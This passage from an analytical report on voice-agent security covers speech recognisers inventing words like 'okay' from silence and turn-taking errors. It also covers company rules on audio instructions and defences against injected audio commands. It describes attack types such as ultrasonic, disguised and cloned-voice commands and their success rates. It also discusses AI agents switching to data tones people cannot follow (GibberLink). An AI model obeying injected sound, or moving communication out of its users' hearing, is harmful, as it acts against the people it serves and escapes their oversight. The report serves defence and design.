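Choices like this explain some of the disagreement between studies, but Whisper's own filter also affects the results. The decoder estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and the standard software can discard the transcript if that probability is above 0.6. With the filter on, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, measured a rate of 76% on the same city noise where Wang and colleagues reported almost 100%. Zolkepli notes that a popular program for running models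 in production doesn't offer the filter, so a product that uses it may do worse than the standard software.

Noise can also add words to a real request. In a 2025 study, Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. Repeated text or phrases Whisper is known to invent appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 12% with ten seconds and 45% with thirty seconds. Pure silence was nearly as harmful as noise. An agent that leaves the microphone open long after a request creates similar conditions.

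### Could an invented phrase pass for a command?

Most of the invented phrases couldn't pass for instructions. In the 2025 study, "thank you" made up a quarter of them and "thanks for watching" a tenth. An agent that received either would probably just give a puzzling reply.

Short words of agreement are more dangerous. "Okay" made up 0.94% of the inventions and appeared in about one in every 260 clips without speech. In *HALAS*, all seven recognisers invented "okay", "yeah" and "ahead", and six invented "yes". If an agent asks "Shall I send it?" after the user has left the room, it could take an invented "okay" as a yes, even if its designers would never let silence count as consent. Alexa's spoken question before a purchase would have the same weakness if Alexa used a recogniser like this.

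Longer passages of invented text can change the meaning of what someone said. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a relationship. Some included instructions to visit a website, and the team warns that such text could assist phishing or prompt injection.

All these studies measured transcripts. None connected the recogniser to an agent with tools or counted how much of the invented text would work as commands. They firmly establish that recognisers invent text, but it is still an inference that this could lead to harmful actions. The inference is most plausible for agents that carry out an important action after a single spoken "yes".

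### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to run a speech detector first and transcribe only the audio it classifies as speech. When Barański and colleagues tried this in 2025 on speech surrounded by other sounds, a detector called Silero cut Whisper's word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Another detector cut it only to 68.3%. However, Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds. Even a perfect speech detector would still pass on speech from a television.

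Software can also search the transcript for phrases that speech recognizers are known to invent and delete them. In the same test, this lowered the error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. But the team had to leave "thank you", "so" and "okay" off its list because people really say them, so the filter leaves in an invented "okay", one of the words that matter most when an agent asks for confirmation. Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases. It matched 54% of large-v3's output for a set of clips without speech, but also about a fifth of the model's output for clips with speech. Such a list is therefore safe only when another check has already established that nobody spoke.

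Calm-Whisper instead changes the recogniser, by retraining some of the decoder's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of the text it draws on for the next word. Switching off three of the 20 heads in each layer cut the rate of inventions on city noise from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the error rate on clear speech from 2.1% to 3.6%. Switching them back on and retraining only those heads, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts, cut inventions to 15.5%, with an error rate of 2.2%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way removed nearly all inventions, but also destroyed its ability to transcribe speech. The 15.5% may be somewhat optimistic, because the same city noise was used to choose the heads.

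Projection leaves the trained model alone and edits its internal state while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared Whisper's state on noise clips that led to invented text with its state on clips that did not, and found a few directions in which the two differed most. If *h* is the state, written as a row of numbers, and the rows of *B* are those directions, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*hB*ᵀ)*B*,

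where *α* sets how much of the difference to remove. The edit raises Whisper's estimate that nobody is speaking, so its filter discards more clips. The table gives their results for large-v3, averaged over three collections of non-speech sounds in the first column.

| Method | Clips without speech that still produced text | Clear speech clips discarded | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|
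| Standard Whisper with its own filter | 47% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Separate speech detector first | 5.2% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Projection only when Whisper suspects there is no speech | 4.1% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 10.5% | 13.0% |

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala argue that the selective version strikes a good balance. For a voice agent, the separate detector looks better because it removed almost as many inventions without discarding any real speech. Discarded speech might include the user's "no" or "stop". *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for another way of editing Whisper's internal state.

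Training a recogniser on noise with empty transcripts can also make it miss speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training had included such examples. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the clips of everyday sounds, but it correctly recovered only 41.1% of the phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

As a remedy, Zolkepli added 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without speech, chosen because a recogniser had failed on them. Its accuracy across 58 languages also fell.

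A fix that works on one set of recordings may not work on another. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that invented no harmful text on the recordings that had exposed the problem in *Careless Whisper*. In *HALAS*, the same model invented text in 21% of the difficult clips.

### Do audio-language models invent speech too?

Some models do invent speech when given only noise, but there is less evidence on how often. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what the speaker says in noise recordings that gave no basis for an answer. Most scored under 10%, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2%. These scores don't show how often the models invented speech, because refusals may have counted as wrong answers.

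*MECAT* (2025) gives clearer examples, though from only two silent clips. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported someone in one clip saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that." Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech in either. Newer models still make claims that the sound doesn't support. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in more than 30% of its responses in *MISHAP-Bench* (September 2026), but that test covers many kinds of false claim, and all ten models did worst on music and best on speech.

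Silence can also change a model's answer without adding any words. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave audio-language models typed questions together with five seconds of silence. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79% right with or without the silence, but 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong. The team had set the model to always pick the most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the switches. Telling the model to focus on useful information didn't help consistently. Taking a majority vote among eight answers cut the switches to 4%, but meant generating every answer eight times. Silence might also change which tool an agent chooses, but the study tested only question answering.

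### When a pause cuts a request short

Users don't press a key to send a spoken request, so a voice agent has to work out when the request is complete. According to *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026), waiting for a fixed length of silence is still a widely used default. This rule can't distinguish a hesitation from the end of a request. If a user says "Cancel my meetings", stops to think and adds "with Ana", an agent that acts during the pause cancels all of them. Checking that the words were recognised correctly or that the user was addressing the agent wouldn't prevent this mistake, because both were true.

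A longer wait would prevent some of these errors, but *Less can be More* (2026) notes that it also slows every reply. Newer systems therefore also use what the person said. In *TASTE2* (2026), a tenth of a second of silence prompts the model to estimate whether the sentence is complete. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared methods on Turkish video calls and got their best timing-based results by combining the wording with the rhythm of the speaker's talk and pauses.

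Designers are also trying to make agents start work sooner. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a system that starts predicting which tool to call once it has six words, and checks again after every five more or after a 0.3-second pause. It does this for look-ups, where a wrong guess wastes a search. A wrong email or payment is harder to undo, and *Heard Enough to Act* (2026) notes that research on understanding unfinished sentences has never dealt with irreversible actions. *RASSG* (2026) proposes cancelling early tool calls when the speaker revises the request, and mentions another system that delays sensitive calls until the user confirms them.

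Tests with recordings of real, hesitant speech show that timing errors are common. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six voice systems spoken tasks that required several tool calls. GPT-Realtime interrupted least often, at 13.5%, and completed 60% of the tasks. Some of the most consistent failures occurred when speakers corrected themselves. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) used the same test and found that a model that waits its turn did better on some measures than the paper's own systems, because it never calls a tool prematurely. The tools were simulated, so the premature calls were observed but harm to real users is only inferred. An agent could still reply promptly and hold any irreversible action until the user has clearly finished.

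## Which sounds should an agent act on, and which should it ignore?

An agent should follow instructions only from a person who is entitled to give them and is speaking to it, and should treat everything else it hears as information. AI companies' published rules are mostly consistent with this. But they were written mainly with text in mind, and some give odd results when an instruction arrives as sound.

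### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, a "chain of command" determines which apply. The October 27 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs, quoted text and "multimodal data", which includes audio, have no authority. The model must treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

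A year later, on October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec. It is reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the rule about audio presumably remains. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. The Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt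 jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

Under the rule about multimodal data in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model looks for instructions in the unquoted plain text of messages from OpenAI, the developer and the user. A user talking to an audio-language model sends audio and no plain text, so, read literally, the rule gives their request no authority. OpenAI can't mean this, because the same document has many examples of spoken requests that the model should fulfil. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio for the language model, so a line from the television becomes plain text in a user message and, on the same literal reading, gets the user's full authority.

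Developers can put outside text in quotation marks or in a block marked as untrusted, but they can't do this to the sound of a television in a microphone recording. The closest rule in the Spec covers users who paste in somebody else's text without marking it. OpenAI wants the model to work out as best it can where the pasted text begins and ends, and to treat that text as quoted. It seems natural to extend this to a voice from the television, but the model would still have to work out which speech came from the television, and that is the hard part.

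One example deals with speech meant for somebody else. While the assistant is explaining the color of the sky, the user says goodbye to someone called Terry. The assistant pauses, the user explains, and the assistant picks up where it left off. Mistaking the remark for a command would do no harm here, because "See you later, Terry!" is not something an agent could carry out. If the user had told Terry to cancel the flight, the model would have to rely on a more general rule: ask before any potentially costly action when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

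### Advice to developers of voice agents

In its prompting guide for the voice model gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI warns that voice agents tend to respond to whatever they hear. It recommends giving the model a tool that does nothing, which the model calls when the latest audio is silence, background noise, hold music, television, a side conversation or other speech not addressed to it. Without this tool, the model might respond to the noise of a dishwasher by saying "I didn't catch that." If the user is clearly speaking to the agent but the words are unintelligible, the agent should ask them to repeat the request, without guessing or calling any tools.

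The sample instructions contradict each other about silence. According to one passage, the model should stay quiet when the audio is silent, and should not say that it didn't catch something. Another passage counts silent audio as unclear audio, for which the model should ask the user to repeat. A developer who copied both would give the model conflicting instructions, which the same guide describes as damaging with this model. The categories also work only if each stretch of audio is of one kind. If the user asks for the weather while a character on television orders a pizza, the audio fits two categories, and the model would ignore the user if it stayed quiet.

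OpenAI's advice for the newer GPT-Live is looser. *Prompting GPT-Live* offers a rule that a cough, music or nearby conversation is not a new request, but suggests adding it only if testing shows the agent reacts to such sounds. OpenAI also presents ordinary side talk as something the model can handle, and the demonstration in *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* invites people to talk briefly to someone nearby and then carry on.

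Two other settings in the GPT-Live guide show that the right rule depends on the agent's job. An agent that listens in the background can respond whenever its topic comes up, even if nobody addressed it. This may be fine for answering questions, but it would be a poor rule for placing orders. An interpreter treats everything the user says as quoted content, including commands, so it translates "Cancel my booking" without canceling anything. This simple rule works because an interpreter never needs to obey anyone while it is translating.

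### Anthropic, Google and Amazon

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, has a rule much like OpenAI's. The January 2026 version distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everyone and everything else. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. The same rule easily applies to a voice message, but it helps less in a kitchen, where the agent hears the user and a guest through the same microphone. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Emphasising character may work better for sounds that no rule covers, but it makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

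Google's guide to its Live API describes an optional feature, proactive audio, that lets Gemini stay silent when what it heard is irrelevant. But relevant speech can come from a source with no authority to instruct the agent, such as a pizza chain's advertisement, which is highly relevant to an agent that orders pizza. Amazon's public instructions on broadcast sound explain how advertisers can avoid waking Alexa, but don't cover what an agent should do if it is already awake.

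### Six candidate rules

These documents and what is known about attacks and accidents suggest six rules for sound. Companies have published some of the rules, at least for text, and others are inferences.

| Candidate rule | Published or inferred |
|---|---|
| Authority comes from an authorised person addressing the agent, never from the sound itself. | Inferred from OpenAI's chain of command and its advice to stay quiet during speech not addressed to the agent |
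| Words in played media are information. | Published for audio and other multimodal data, but with no method for telling played media from the user |
| A sound event, such as an alarm, may inform the agent but not command it. | Inferred |
| Silence is not consent. | Inferred from OpenAI's advice to wait until the user clearly confirms |
| Consequential actions need a confirmation that surrounding sound cannot supply. | The need for confirmation is published; the protection against surrounding sound is inferred |
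| The agent mentions command-like sounds that it noticed. | Published for pasted text, inferred for sound |

The most basic rule is about authority. An agent should act on a request only if the speaker is entitled to make it and is addressing the agent. Latif and colleagues treat these as separate conditions.

The main danger of treating silence as consent would come from timeouts. For example, an agent might announce that it is about to send a message, then send it if nobody objects within five seconds. But the user may have left the room, or the agent may miss a quiet "no". OpenAI advises against acting until the user clearly confirms, which rules this out for purchases and other changes. A user could still ask for such an arrangement in advance. That request would then authorize the agent to act, though the agent would have to be very good at hearing objections.

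In OpenAI's guide, how much confirmation an agent needs depends on the action. A simple look-up needs none. An agent should draft or summarise a message before sending it, and before a payment it should confirm the amount, the recipient and the consequence. In the guide's example, the agent reads out a balance of $248.16 and asks whether to charge the card. The guide does not address where the answer comes from, so a "yes" from the television, or one that the recogniser invented, would also count as confirmation. Tapping the phone's screen or pressing a button would avoid this weakness. For someone whose hands are busy, the screen could show a randomly chosen word to read aloud. An earlier recording could not contain that word, but anyone else who could see the screen could read it too.

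OpenAI warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. To avoid this, the Spec has the user and the agent agree in advance on a scope, including which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when its permission runs out. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope. The owner of a home agent might let anyone change the lights but require a tap on the phone to spend more than $20.

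According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's 2026 version moved the principle on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. He regretted this, though an AI model he consulted predicted it would change little in practice. The risk for a voice agent is that it could hear "Stop asking me before every order" from a guest or a video and treat it as the user's instruction. The agent should therefore drop confirmations only after the user confirms that instruction in a way that surrounding sound can't imitate. This is also an inference.

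### Should the agent mention what it heard?

In a text example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The assistant should write the summary, point out the strange instruction and forward nothing unless the user asks it to. Similarly, after summarising a voice message, an agent could add that the message contained a request to forward the user's calendar, and that it had not done so.

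In a room, this rule conflicts with OpenAI's advice to stay quiet during television and side conversations. An agent that announced every command it declined to follow would be very annoying during a cooking show, and might also be rude. In another of the Spec's examples, the assistant should not tell a user who wants help with a problem to turn off the television first.

A reasonable compromise is for the agent to speak up about commands in material that the user handed over, because the user asked about that material and may not have heard all of it. For commands in room sound, the agent could write a note on the screen, and interrupt only if the command was for something serious or kept coming back. If someone used an inaudible command, the user would have heard nothing, so a note about a rejected request to share their location might be the only sign of an attack.

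### Trying the rules on hard cases

An agent that ignored a smoke alarm would be failing its user, even though the alarm contains no words and comes from no authorised person. Under the rule about sound events, the alarm is information, so the agent can tell the user about it, loudly if necessary. iPhones already have a setting that listens for such alarms and sends a notification, which helps deaf people. But a simpler instruction to stay quiet during "background noise" might stop gpt-realtime-2 from mentioning the alarm, since OpenAI notes that it follows instructions more literally than earlier models did.

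Whether the agent should call the fire brigade is a harder question. In the Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue goals that the user hasn't stated, even helpful ones, and the alarm might be coming from a film. But somebody overcome by smoke can't confirm anything. It is probably best to let the owner decide beforehand. If she has told the agent to phone her daughter whenever the alarm sounds and nobody responds, the agent is following her instruction, and the alarm is only the trigger.

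Some people can't speak and instead type or select words that a speech-generating device says aloud. A microphone picks this up as a synthetic voice from a loudspeaker, much like an advertisement. These people couldn't use a voice agent at all if its rule about played media were to ignore every command from a loudspeaker, or if it rejected synthetic voices to defend against cloning. The rule has to depend on who chose the words and whom they were meant for, whatever produced the sound. The user could register the device with the agent. The device's voice alone would be weak evidence that a command came from the user, because many devices share the same few voices. The device could also send the text directly over a secure connection, which would be more reliable than sound.

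In another case, a user records a memo while driving and later tells the agent, "Do what I said in the memo." The memo has no authority by itself because it is a recording, but the user's request gives it some. OpenAI allows this kind of delegation. When outside material contains instructions that the user may have meant the model to follow, OpenAI says the model should ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could cause serious harm. In unclear cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

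So the agent can add milk to the shopping list, but should check before making a bank transfer mentioned in the memo. It should check even if the memo is in the user's own voice, because the car radio may have been on or someone may have altered the file. In a parallel case in the Spec, the user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has edited the page. The assistant should ask before switching off two-factor authentication. Delegation can also be partial. In another example, a shop's assistant follows a customer's written style preferences but ignores the line demanding free shipping.

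An agent may correctly recognize that a guest is a real person speaking to it, and understand her request, but still not know whether to obey. Most hosts would be happy for it to turn the music down when a guest asks, but not to read out their email. OpenAI's chain of command has one level for users and doesn't rank owners, children and visitors separately, so a household has to set those ranks itself, for instance through the agreed scope.

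An agent should act more readily on requests to stop than on other requests. A guest who shouts "Stop!" may have noticed something that the owner hasn't, and a needless pause usually does little harm. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution calls for less scrutiny of requests that Claude be more careful than of requests that unlock something. But abandoning a task halfway can do harm. OpenAI distinguishes "Stop talking", which silences GPT-Live while its background work continues, from "Cancel my booking", which is an action. A home agent could let anyone silence it or put a pending action on hold, but let only the owner cancel the action.

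The rule that a sound event can't command needs an exception. A sound event can carry a command if someone with authority has fixed its meaning in advance and the agent is expecting it. For example, a bank's phone agent may treat the keypad tones for "1" as an instruction to block a lost card, but only because the bank assigned them that meaning and has just asked the caller to press a key. Outside that exchange, the agent should ignore them. The tones also don't identify the person who pressed the key, so the bank still has to check who is calling.

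GibberLink is a demonstration that Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a hackathon in February 2025. One AI agent phones a hotel about a wedding on behalf of a customer, and another answers for the hotel. Once they have established that both are AI, they switch from speech to data tones, which sound like chirps. The developers had set this up, so the agents had permission to switch. An agent that agreed to such a switch on its own would be making a consequential choice, because the people it works for could no longer follow the call by ear. It would at least need to keep a readable transcript.

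An agent should give a message sent in data tones no more authority than the same message in speech. The hotel's agent works for the hotel, so the customer's agent should treat "The deposit is now $2,000, please pay" as an offer to report to the customer, whether it arrives in English or in tones. An agent that overhears data tones in a café should ignore them, even if it can decode them.

### What the rules would cost

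Stricter rules will make agents miss real requests. People don't always use a name or turn towards the device, and someone who has fallen in the bathroom may just shout for help. Repeating a missed request is usually easier than reversing a payment, which favours caution for risky actions and quick responses for harmless ones. A cry for help needs special treatment because it matters a great deal and the person may be unable to repeat it. The agent could ask whether the person is all right, which does little harm if the cry came from a film.

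Repeating a request is also harder for some people than others. In OpenAI's sample instructions, the agent responds to unclear audio with "Sorry, could you repeat that clearly?", which a person with aphasia or a speech impairment may not be able to do. Speakers with aphasia are already more exposed to invented text, and a cautious agent would also question them more often. OpenAI tells the agent not to use the same clarification twice, but rewording the question doesn't help much if the person still has to answer by voice. The agent should offer another way to reply, such as choosing between two options on a screen.

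Reading a code back digit by digit, as OpenAI advises, would similarly be quick for most callers but exhausting for someone who answers through a speech-generating device. Such a user also needs longer pauses to compose each sentence, and an agent that treats a pause as the end of a request will keep cutting them off. Designers should keep confirmation but test any rule with these users before making it the default.

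Bystanders' privacy is a more awkward problem, because it gets worse as the agent follows the rules more carefully. The agent has to analyse a voice to decide that it belongs to a guest. It also has to keep a command-like sound long enough to report it, and the report might reveal to a parent what a teenager said on the phone. Guests have rarely agreed to any of this. An agent could reduce the intrusion by analysing sound on the device, immediately deleting speech that isn't meant for it, and noting only that it ignored a purchase request, without giving the words or the speaker. This would make the notes less useful for investigating an attack, so a maker has to choose between protecting bystanders' privacy and keeping more useful notes.

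### When the agent mistakes the source

All these rules depend on where a sound came from, which the agent can only estimate. If it mistakes an attacker's hidden signal for its user's request, it can follow every rule and still do what the attacker wants.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of hidden commands that the agent mistakes for its user's requests, and let *c* be how reliably it refuses commands that it knows came from somewhere else. If it carries out everything it believes its user asked for, the share of hidden commands that succeed is

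*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*).

If *e* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.9, 37% of the commands succeed. Training the agent to respect the rules perfectly (*c* = 1) only lowers this to 30%. To lower it further, the agent has to get better at telling sources apart.

Some attacks can work even if the agent avoids this mistake, because a recording of the AudioHijack kind may steer the model's reply without the model ever evaluating it as an instruction. The rules also fail to stop an "okay" that a recogniser invented, since the agent treats it as something the user said.

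The rule about confirmation can still help in these cases, but only if software outside the model enforces it. In GPT-Live, OpenAI makes the developer's application responsible for permissions and confirmations, while the voice model only manages the conversation. This division is sound but doesn't guarantee much, because the application might get its confirmation by having the same model ask aloud and report that the user agreed. A signal that fooled the model about the request may then fool it about the answer too. If the application instead waits for a tap on the owner's phone, the hidden command can still produce a payment request, but no money moves until the owner taps.

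## How can a system decide whether a command was meant for it?

A voice agent has to infer whether a command was meant for it from the speaker's tone of voice and identity, the conversation just before, and the direction of the sound. Each of these can mislead it in a different way. The agent also needs a rule for how much evidence each action requires, because an unwanted payment does far more harm than an unwanted weather forecast.

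### Speech addressed to a device

People tend to speak louder, more slowly and at a higher pitch to a machine than to each other. Detectors of device-directed speech use these differences, and some also use the words spoken.

*Selective Attention System (SAS)*, a paper from the company Attention Labs, describes a detector that runs on the device before any speech recogniser. It first compares several microphones to find the main speaker and suppress sound from other directions. A small neural network then scores the utterance from 0 to 1. A third component multiplies this score by another number between 0 and 1, based on the last eight seconds. This number stays near 1 if somebody has just been talking to the device, so an ambiguous follow-up such as "turn that on" can pass. It drops towards 0 if two people have been chatting with each other. SAS forwards the speech only if the result reaches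 a threshold, normally 0.70.

The company tested SAS on 60 hours of English conversation in homes and offices. Without a camera, SAS caught 83% of the speech addressed to the device, and 89% of what it forwarded was meant for the device. Adding a camera, which provides evidence from posture and gaze, raised these figures to 93% and 97%. The look-back mattered most, since removing it from the camera version lowered a score that combines the two figures from 0.95 to 0.57. But the company had deliberately included many ambiguous utterances, so the look-back may help less in ordinary use. Nobody outside the company has audited the results.

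Television dialogue causes the most false triggers. A character who asks "What did you say?" sounds much like somebody questioning an assistant. With a television on, SAS wrongly forwarded 7.8% of speech not meant for it, up from 2.1%, apparently even with a camera. Raising the threshold to 0.82 cut this to 3.4%, but SAS then missed another 6% of real requests.

Even these small percentages matter, because most speech in a home isn't for the device. The company's example assumes 100 stretches of speech an hour, of which eight are requests. At the television rate, SAS would forward about seven requests and seven pieces of other speech. With the higher threshold, it would forward about seven requests and three pieces of other speech. An agent behind this detector would still need another check before doing anything important.

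The look-back can also cause errors. If a user asks the device for something and then says "do it again" to a friend, SAS may forward the remark because the device was just in use. SAS also performs worse in larger groups, and its combined score fell below 0.75 in early tests with five people.

Google's proactive audio feature relies partly on the topic to decide whether to respond. In an example from Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, two people are talking about food, and Gemini responds only to Italian cooking. It ignores a remark about French cuisine but answers the question "do you know how to make a pizza?" even though the speaker could just as well have been asking the other person.

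### Whose voice is it?

Speaker verification compares a new recording with one that the user made during set-up. As *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) explains, the program reduces each recording to a set of numbers describing the voice, calculates how similar the two sets are, and accepts the speaker if

*f*(set-up recording, new recording) ≥ *τ*.

A lower threshold *τ* lets in more impostors, and a higher one rejects the real user more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common.

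*Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) cites a test in which one verifier's equal error rate was 6.1% with human impostors but 32.6% with speech from Tacotron 2, a synthesiser that is now old. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* that voice cloning has made good imitations cheap to produce in large numbers. Unlike a replayed recording, a cloned voice can also give commands that the real speaker never spoke. Current defences therefore usually combine the verifier with a fake-speech detector. An attacker may also use an adversarial perturbation to push the verifier's similarity score over the threshold.

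Verification can fail even without an attacker. Latif and colleagues note that verification gets worse with short utterances and overlapping voices, and many commands are only two or three words long. Guests have no set-up recording to compare against. Even a perfect match to the user's voice wouldn't show that she was speaking to the agent.

### A person or a loudspeaker?

Liveness detection tries to tell a person in the room from a recording or a synthetic voice. According to *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025), researchers have used the small pops that breath makes on a microphone, and sonar and wireless signals that sense the speaker. Defences against ultrasound, such as EarArray, don't make this distinction, because a replayed voice has ordinary frequencies.

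The history of fake-speech detection gives reason to distrust high scores. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes a 2015 competition in which detectors were nearly perfect on synthesis methods they had trained on but very poor on one they hadn't, because they had learned the quirks of particular programs. In 2017, 49 teams competed to detect replayed recordings. Other researchers later found that some recordings contained giveaways, such as stretches of perfect digital silence, so a detector could sometimes get the right answer without recognising replay. King considers unfamiliar methods the hardest problem and warns that every detector also marks some real speech as fake. A specific cue such as breath pops is easy to imitate once attackers know about it.

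Newer liveness detectors show the same weakness. In *AuthGlass*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recorded 42 people wearing smart glasses fitted with 16 microphones, then compared ways of telling the wearer's live voice from other sound. Several existing methods were almost perfect against the loudspeaker they were trained on, but all did worse against attacks they had not seen, and one dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing.

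Direction and distance were more reliable cues. A wearer's voice always starts at the same place, so it reaches each microphone with a typical delay and loudness. The team averaged this pattern over genuine speech and set a cut-off that accepted 97% of that speech, without training on any attacks. The method was over 96% accurate against six kinds of attack from the surroundings, but only 76% accurate against sound from roughly the wearer's own position. The latter figure rose above 96% when the team used only the microphones most sensitive to position, and was about 94% with the four or five microphones that commercial glasses have. The team chose the microphones by trying combinations on the same benchmark, so these last figures may be somewhat optimistic.

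Glasses are an easy case because the user's mouth is always a few centimetres away, whereas the owner of a smart speaker may talk from across the room or right next to the television. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses several microphones to map where the sound energy comes from, which helps tell a mouth from a loudspeaker because they spread sound differently. Replay detectors that use only one microphone have done badly in new rooms and on new devices, according to *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (2025). The device therefore has to compare the signals from its microphones before it reduces the recording to one channel, and send the result along with the sound.

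Liveness is also weak evidence that the agent should obey a command. The test would accept an order shouted by a guest in the hallway but reject one from a user who speaks through a speech-generating device.

### Separating voices that overlap

Liu and colleagues, who tested commands played while a user was speaking, also built a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It needs no set-up recording, so it suits devices that strangers share.

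CADV first splits the recording into a main track, which it takes to be the user, and a second track. If the second track is loud enough to matter, CADV compares the voices on the two tracks. How similar they must be to count as the same voice depends on how loud the second track is, because voices are harder to compare reliably when speech is quiet. If the voices differ, a speech recogniser transcribes the second track to check that it contains meaningful words and not just a laugh or an interjection. CADV blocks the input only if all three checks point to an injected command.

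It detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the type. Many commands still got through.

| Type of command | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic, as in DolphinAttack | 82% | 34% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Very high-pitched | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Disguised as noise | 49% | 6% |
| Speeded up | 42% | 20% |

Average success across all ten types in the benchmark fell from 49% to 14%. CADV also did better than warnings in the prompt on the one model where the team compared defences. Such warnings can take effect only after the model has received the mixture of voices.

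CADV's main weakness is ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues mixed harmless requests with recorded background sound and counted how often CADV raised a false alarm. The rate was 1.5% or less in a station, a street, a bus and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. Much of this is due to the last check, which tests whether the second voice is saying something meaningful. In a meeting, it nearly always is. They suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm, but acknowledge that this would be a nuisance.

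The comparison also depends on the attacker sounding different from the user. A replayed or cloned copy of the user's voice could match the main track. And if an attacker speaks while the user is silent, there is no second voice to compare, so CADV can't replace a check on who is talking.

### How sure is sure enough?

This evidence gives the agent probabilities, but it still has to choose what to do. Latif and colleagues propose a formula for making that choice, adapted from an older rule about when a classifier should decline to answer.

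Let *p* be the probability that an authorised user intended the action. A correct action brings a gain *G*, a wrong one costs *C*, and asking a question costs the user some effort, *κ*. If the agent acts, the average result is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

If it asks, and the answer always clears up the doubt, the result is *G* − *κ*. Acting is at least as good as asking when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* ≥ *G* − *κ*.

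Collecting the terms gives (1 − *p*)(*G* + *C*) ≤ *κ*, or

*p* ≥ 1 − *κ*/(*G* + *C*).

Suppose *G* is 1 and *κ* is 0.3, so asking a question takes away a little under a third of the benefit of getting the request right. The threshold is then 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85 for an action that is easy to undo (*C* = 1) and 1 − 0.3/11 ≈ 0.97 for one that is hard to undo (*C* = 10). The same evidence may therefore be enough for the system to read out the weather but not to place an order.

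If errors about the addressee, the speaker's authority and the words are independent, an agent would have to be about 99% sure of each to reach the higher threshold of 0.97. If it were 95% sure of each, then out of 1,000 commands, about 950 would be meant for the agent, about 902 of those would come from an authorised person, and the agent would have the words right in about 857 of those. The combined confidence would be about 0.86, which barely passes the lower threshold.

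Even if all three errors always happened together, *p* would be only 0.95, still too low for the costly action.

The formula compares only acting and asking, and it assumes that somebody was addressing the agent. If that is in doubt, the agent may do better to stay silent. Let *α* be the probability that the speech was for the agent, and *M* the cost of ignoring a real request. Asking is then worth *αG* − *κ* on average, and silence −*αM*, so asking is better only when

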